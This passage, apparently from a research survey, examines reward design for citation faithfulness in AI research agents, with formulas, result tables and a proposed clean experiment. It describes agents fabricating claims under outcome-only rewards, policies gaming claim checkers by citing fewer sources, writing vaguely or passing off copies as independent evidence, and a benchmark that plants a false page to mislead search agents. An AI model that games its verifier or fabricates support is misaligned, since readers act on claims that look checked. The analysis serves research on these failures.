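$$r_{\text{faith}}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i & \text{if every } f_i>\tau\\[1ex] -\alpha & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

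where $\tau$ is a minimum for each claim and $\alpha$ is a penalty. A claim without a citation has an $f_i$ of 0, so it always triggers the penalty. The full reward is

$$R=r_{\text{acc}}\,\mathbb{1}(r_{\text{faith}}>0)+\lambda_2 r_{\text{valid}}+\lambda_3 r_{\text{faith}}+\lambda_4 r_{\text{concise}}$$

If nine claims are strongly supported and one is invented, the agent gets no credit for a correct answer and also incurs the penalty. The validity term, $r_{\text{valid}}$, rewards searches that return relevant text. The last term penalises extra searches, because an agent could otherwise collect many passages and cite them all for each claim to raise the chance that one passes.

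The main comparison uses a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or its cited passages don't support it, so the fabrication rate includes honest mistakes. GPT-5.5 judged both the fabrication rate and the reliability score, which averages ratings for correctness, relevance, factual support, consistency and overclaiming.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Fabricated claims (%) | Reliability score (0 to 5) |
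|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 69.6 | 16.5 | 3.42 |
| Outcome reward | 74.6 | 31.8 | 3.65 |
| Full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 | 4.38 |

Outcome-only training nearly doubled the rate of fabricated claims, but the reliability score still rose, apparently because correct answers also increased. A developer who looked only at this combined score would have missed the rise in fabrication.

The agent trained with the full reward didn't reach its low rate by including less in its answers. For 800 questions, physicians listed the evidence claims a good answer should contain, and the agent's F1 against these lists rose from 58.7 with the outcome reward to 82.6 with the full reward. Its score on the safety part of HealthBench rose by 13.2 points.

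This is the largest effect in any of these studies, and the evaluation used a different kind of model from the one that supplied the reward. Both models apply the same test, though, so they may make the same mistakes. The two rewards also differ in more than the gate, since the full one adds terms for search quality and brevity.

The method may not suit long reports. These questions have answers that a program can mark right or wrong, and the reward checks a separate list of evidence instead of prose. The check is also pass-or-fail, so one failure among a long report's many claims would cancel all credit for accuracy.

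### The results side by side

| Training | Comparison | Change | Judge | Does it isolate the claim check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Before and after reinforcement learning | Precision 65.3 to 90.5%, recall 51.6 to 71.6% | Different from training | No, a rubric supplied most of the reward |
| DR Tulu, two branches | With and without the citation reward after step 650 | Average quality 60.6 with, 61.2 without | Each benchmark's own | Only for steps 650 to 1,300, with no separate citation scores |
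| DeepRubric-8B | Before and after reinforcement learning | Precision 83.9 to 91.5%, recall 61.4 to 72.2% | The benchmark's own | No, a rubric had half the weight in the reward |
| Thomson's small model | Start and end of the first stage | Supported claims 47 to 65% | Same as training | No, other rewards were active |
| C-GRPO, 30 billion parameters | Against the outcome reward | Supported facts 5.3 to 6.6, out of about 10 | Same method as the reward | Partly, since it also adds a list of required facts |
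| Medical agent | Against the outcome reward | Fabricated claims 31.8 to 4.7% | Different from training | Partly, since it also adds search and brevity terms |

Citation support improved wherever these studies measured it directly. The comparisons with outcome-only training give good reason to think that checking evidence prevents a decline on questions with short answers. The evidence is weaker for long reports, because none of these studies compares the citations of two agents trained identically from the first step except for the claim check.

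### What a clean test would need

A clean test would start every run from the same supervised model, with the same questions, tools and rubric. One group of runs would never use the citation reward, and another would use it throughout. A third could reward any citation that appears in the tool log, to separate learning to add citations from learning to choose sources that support the claims. Each group needs several runs because two runs with identical settings can differ by a point or more.

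This needn't take much compute. DeepRubric-8B made most of its citation gains in 75 steps, which took about 402 GPU-hours. At that rate, four runs in each of the three groups would take about 4,800 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what DR Tulu's final run used, though the two projects used different GPUs.

The final reports should answer new questions, and a verifier from a different model family should judge them. For a stronger test, some runs could train with verifier A and others with verifier B, and both verifiers could then score all the reports. If each policy improves only according to its own verifier, it has mostly learned to pass that verifier. The evaluation should also count supported claims per report and measure rubric coverage, so that a policy can't appear more faithful just by writing less.

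People would then need to read a sample of claims alongside the text the agent retrieved, without knowing which reward had produced each report. About 290 claims per group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 70 to 80 percent in the share of claims the text supports, and about 1,250 to detect a rise from 70 to 75 percent. The sample should be larger in practice, because claims in the same report tend to share sources and mistakes. Two people should judge each claim independently, since even specialists miss many planted errors.

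They should also check reports from before reinforcement learning. Comparing their verdicts with the training verifier's on reports from before and after training would show whether the verifier had begun to accept more unsupported claims, and how much of the rise in reward came from that.

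## When the sources are wrong, outdated or contradictory

Suppose again that the annual report of Ostrey's bus operator misprinted 3.4 million passenger trips as 4.1 million. A claim-check reward then gives the policy more credit for repeating the error than for correcting it without a source.

| What the report states | Thomson's factuality reward | DR Tulu's claim score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 million, citing the annual report | 1 | 1 |
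| 3.4 million, citing the annual report | 0 | 0 |
| 3.4 million, with no citation | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3.4 million, citing a regulator's ticket data | 1 | 1 |

The third row assumes that the paragraph has no other citations. A correction with a good source receives the same reward as the misprint, so searching for one doesn't increase the reward. If the policy can produce the real total from earlier training, the reward discourages it from doing so. Under Thomson's weights, an uncited correction lowers the reward of a forty-claim report by only about 0.02. But when eight reports are otherwise equal and only one contains the correction, GRPO gives that report an advantage of −2.65.

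In practice, too, a report can be faithful to its sources but inaccurate. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) compared agents' articles with the sources they cited and with Wikipedia articles that had passed a quality review. An agent that ran GPT-4.1 in the LangChain framework had the lowest rate of conflict with its own sources (2.94 percent) and the highest with Wikipedia (24.69 percent). Unreliable sources probably explain this, though the rates alone don't prove it. The same framework with GPT-5 had low rates of both, so a developer doesn't have to choose between faithfulness and accuracy.

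### Two pages, two figures

Often the agent can't tell which source is wrong. Suppose it retrieves a council page that says 12 percent of Ostrey's bus passengers used to drive, and a university study that puts the share at 18 percent.

| What the report states | Likely average claim score |
|---|---|
| 12 percent, citing the council | 1 |
| 18 percent, citing the university | 1 |
| 12 percent in one section and 18 percent in another, each with its own source | 1 |
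| Both figures together, with a note that the sources disagree | 1 |
| "About 15 percent", citing both | 0 |

The check catches the invented compromise, but the policy gets no extra reward for telling the reader about the disagreement.

Thomson's reward pools the sources cited in a paragraph, so it may even favour putting the two figures in separate paragraphs. If both are in one paragraph and the judge reads the university study first, it could stop there and mark the council's 12 percent as contradicted. Chen and colleagues don't specify which verdict should apply in such a case.

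A consistency check would catch a report that gives both figures in different places. Chen and colleagues use one for evaluation but not for training. A program finds pairs of claims with similar meanings, and a judge tests those pairs for contradictions. Each contradictory pair counts five times as much as a consistent one, but a forty-claim report has 780 possible pairs. If all of them count, one contradiction lowers the score by less than 1 percent, which may be why every model Chen and colleagues tested scored at least 0.97. Using this check as a reward could also teach the policy to remove the contradiction by leaving out one of the figures.

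Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, describe the same problem in measures such as FActScore, which count a claim as supported if any document supports it. In their example, a response gets a perfect score even though some documents contradict four of its six claims. Their alternative labels each claim against each document separately. If $D^+$ is the set of documents that support a claim and $D^-$ the set that contradict it, the claim's conflict ratio is

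$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}$$

A flat statement that 12 percent of passengers used to drive has a ratio of 1/2. The ratio falls to 0 if the sentence instead says that estimates range from 12 to 18 percent, because each page supports part of that sentence and partial support counts as support.

Language models can detect such conflicts well when given the documents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly classified 93.5 percent of 2,293 test cases as conflicting or not. Getting models to acknowledge conflicts was harder. On 100 contested questions, with the strongest instruction to write a balanced answer, the share of conflicting claims fell only from 51.3 to 50.2 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and rose from 53.9 to 55.8 percent for Qwen3-32B.

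Liu and colleagues also gave the conflict labels to a model as feedback, which made its answers more truthful, but they didn't use the score as a training reward. If the program checked only the documents cited, a policy trained to lower the score could do so by citing fewer of them. It could also write that "some passengers used to drive", which neither page contradicts.

### Should a writer overrule its sources?

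Defenders of faithfulness as a separate goal point out that a reader can trace an error copied from a source. Anyone who doubts the 4.1 million can open the annual report, find the same number and see that the operator made the mistake. If the writer can replace its sources' figures, a reader who finds a discrepancy has to work out whether it is a correction or a hallucination.

The writer's own knowledge may also be poor. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory, Thomson's small model got 22.5 percent right and the large one 54.4 percent. The questions are difficult, but so are many of the details in a research report. A writer that often overruled its sources from memory could easily introduce more errors than it fixed.

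The opposing argument is that tracing an error helps only the readers who check, and most will take a cited claim as true. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of misleading evidence, makes this point about financial analysis and due diligence, where it says people act on an agent's conclusion without rereading every source, but it doesn't measure how often.

The defence works well against a policy that corrects figures from memory, but much less well when the agent has retrieved pages giving both 12 percent and 18 percent and reports only one figure. A reader who follows the citation will find a page that supports that figure and have no reason to look further. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly treats grounding in the evidence, consistency across sources and completeness as separate objectives that a good report must meet together.

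### What one false page can do

*DRNOISE* tested how agents respond to a false page in the collection they search. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the right answer, Brindle Components, but two separate sets of records lead to it. The researchers added a short trade review that names another supplier, Orison Fabrication.

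The table shows averages over three runs for the four models that did well without the false page.

| Model | Correct without the false page (%) | Correct with it (%) | Correct answers that switched to the false one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one truthful record in every task, but with the false page present it made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers put all the records and the false page into its prompt, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. Similarly, Thomson's models scored at least 97 percent on a test that supplies contradictory documents. The main weakness therefore seems to be how agents search and when they stop.

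A claim check could make the problem worse. It gives full credit to an answer that names Orison and cites the trade review, but an answer that names Brindle needs several records as evidence, and a verifier that reads only some of them will find partial support at best.

The tasks are hard because only the falsehood is stated outright. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a page that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page present rose from 12 to 63 percent. A general instruction to verify evidence raised it to 28 percent. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67 percent, but they more or less described how the task misleads the model. These follow-up tests used a single run.

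### Naming, ranking and dating sources

The simplest remedy is to attribute the claim. "The bus operator reports 4.1 million trips" is true even if the operator miscounted, and readers can see whose number it is. A claim extractor has to keep the attribution, or the sentence becomes identical to one that states the figure as fact. Even then, both versions earn 1, so the developer needs a separate criterion that favours attribution. It would be more useful to apply that criterion only when a figure comes from an interested party or another page contradicts it, because readers couldn't tell doubtful figures from safe ones if every sentence were attributed.

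A developer could also multiply each claim's score by a grade for its source. Suppose the campaign group's leaflet on traffic gets a grade of 0.5 and the university's traffic count gets 0.9. Reporting the leaflet's 8 percent fall would earn 0.5, and reporting the university's 3 percent 0.9. But grades wouldn't help with the misprint, because the annual report is the official source. They would also discourage the policy from reporting a true fact that appears only in a low-graded source, such as a residents' forum.

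In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer in 84.0 percent of the tasks it had previously got right when the false page was a trade review, 82.7 percent when it was an official audit report, and 54.3 percent when it was an anonymous forum post. Agents evidently discount some weak sources already, and a reward for citing official ones could make them trust a false audit report even more.

Judging whether a source is out of date is no easier. A council notice from 2023 is still the best source for the day fares ended, but a 2023 page about the scheme's yearly cost may be out of date. The program would have to decide for each claim whether a newer page should replace an older one.

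### Overruled precedents

This problem is particularly clear in legal research. A later court may have overruled a recent judgment while an older one is still binding. Chen and colleagues point out that a document can be valid in itself and still be the wrong answer to a question, for reasons that don't appear in its text. Their factuality reward can't detect this, because a claim that matches an overruled judgment counts as entailed.

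They train the model to detect overruling as a separate legal task. The model has to identify pairs of paragraphs in which one decision overrules part of another, and its reward is the F1 score of its list against the correct pairs. If the model lists five pairs and finds three of the four correct ones, its precision is 0.6, its recall 0.75 and its reward 0.67. Ordinary code can compute this, but only if someone has already recorded the overrulings. Few other subjects keep comparable records of which statements are out of date.

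Chen and colleagues also test whether a model will draft an argument that relies on an overruled precedent when a user tells it to. They report only the average of this test and one other, but they list the other test's scores separately, so this test's scores can be worked out if the two have equal weight. On that assumption, the large version of the open model they started from scored about 81 percent. Its score fell to about 33 percent after a first stage of training that changed the model's values, and the finished model scored about 63 percent. The small version scored 42, 40 and 53 percent at the same three points.

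The later training may therefore have helped, but it included many other rewards, and the large model still finished well below its starting point. The test also measures whether a model will resist a user's instructions, so a model that can identify the precedent as overruled could still fail.

### Searching for the other side

A checker can compare a claim with several sources instead of only the cited one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToE*, built a fact-checking system that can search the web, academic papers, fact-checking sites and social media. One of its eight actions is to search for evidence against the claim. A language model labels each page as supporting, refuting or neutral, and notes whether it is official and whether it is an original report or a copy. A small network then estimates how likely the claim is to be true and how reliable that estimate is. If the estimate's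 reliability is below 0.7, the system splits the claim into two to four parts and investigates each one.

ToE was tested on 200 false claims, half of them rewritten to sound more convincing and half backed by misleading passages planted in the search results. With DeepSeek-V3.2, ToE rejected 64 percent of the claims, and the best competing method rejected 40 percent. With a smaller model, ToE led by only 54 to 52 percent. The test included no true claims, so it doesn't measure how many of those ToE would reject. In another test, apparently of only 30 claims, removing the search for counter-evidence lowered accuracy from 80 to 63 percent.

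ToE is a fact-checker. Its developers trained its search policy with a bonus of 0.1 for finding an authoritative source and further credit for searches that change the verdict or make it seem more reliable. This reward doesn't depend on whether the verdict is right, so a search that finds a persuasive but false page can also earn credit. The developers didn't use ToE to reward a report writer.

Using such a system in training would be expensive. It takes 5.4 steps per claim on average, so checking eight reports of forty claims each could take about 1,700 searches, or roughly $60 per question at $35 per thousand searches. For the claim that 12 percent of passengers used to drive, the system would probably return "uncertain", and the developer would still have to decide how to reward a disputed figure.

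### Rewarding disclosure

Counting the sources on each side doesn't settle a dispute, because many pages repeat each other. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed a check of the final answer. In 33.2 percent, the cited pages looked like independent sources but weren't. Another 12.5 percent ignored a conflict between sources.

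Their training reward addresses both faults. A judge checks an answer in up to six steps and stops at the first failure. The answer gets a label $y$ from 1 to 7 and a reward of $(y-1)/6$. Suppose the agent has also retrieved a newspaper article that repeats the council's figure of 12 percent, and an independent survey that agrees with that figure.

| Answer | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 percent, with no citation | 1 | 0 |
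| 12 percent, citing only the council | 2 | 0.17 |
| 12 percent, citing the council and the newspaper | 3 | 0.33 |
| 12 percent, citing the council and the survey, without mentioning the university | 4 | 0.50 |
| Mentions a higher estimate but not where it comes from | 5 | 0.67 |
| Attributes both estimates but prefers the weaker evidence | 6 | 0.83 |
| Attributes both and weighs authority, date and consistency | 7 | 1 |

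If the retrieved pages all agree, an answer can also reach 7 by summarising them accurately.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward alone, using a 4-billion-parameter judge. They kept the search results fixed, so the model learned only to write the final answer. On 512 questions, the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a separate judge.

Much of that gain came from basic citation habits. The number of answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20, and the number that reached the conflict step rose from 161 to 316. Among those that reached it, the share that missed a conflict fell only from 39 to 35 percent. The model improved much more at citing several independent sources than at noticing disagreement. Zhao and colleagues state that the reward measures grounding rather than truth, and they didn't test whether the answers became more accurate.

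The reward also gives some honest answers low scores. If the operator's annual report is the only original source for passenger numbers, no truthful answer can get a label above 3. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a limit they all share cancels out, but an answer that presents copies of the report's figures as independent evidence could score higher than the honest ones.

A long report with forty claims would need up to 240 judge calls if each claim went through six steps. An agent that chooses its own searches could also avoid finding conflicts by never looking for a second opinion. That was not possible in this experiment because the search results were fixed.

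DR Tulu's evolving rubrics offer a partial solution. If only one of eight attempts finds the university's 18 percent figure, the model that writes new criteria can add one for mentioning it, and the other seven reports lose credit. Shao and colleagues also test a related skill, combining evidence to judge whether a gene variant is eligible for treatment, but only for evaluation.

A separate search for contradictions, as in the rewards based on independent evidence, could catch conflicts that all eight attempts missed. The misprinted passenger total would then lose credit only if the real figure had been published somewhere. The policy could regain that credit by reporting both numbers, without deciding which was right. Requiring that decision would ask too much of both the policy and the judge, since even the specialists in the *DeepFact* study often misjudged claims in their own fields.
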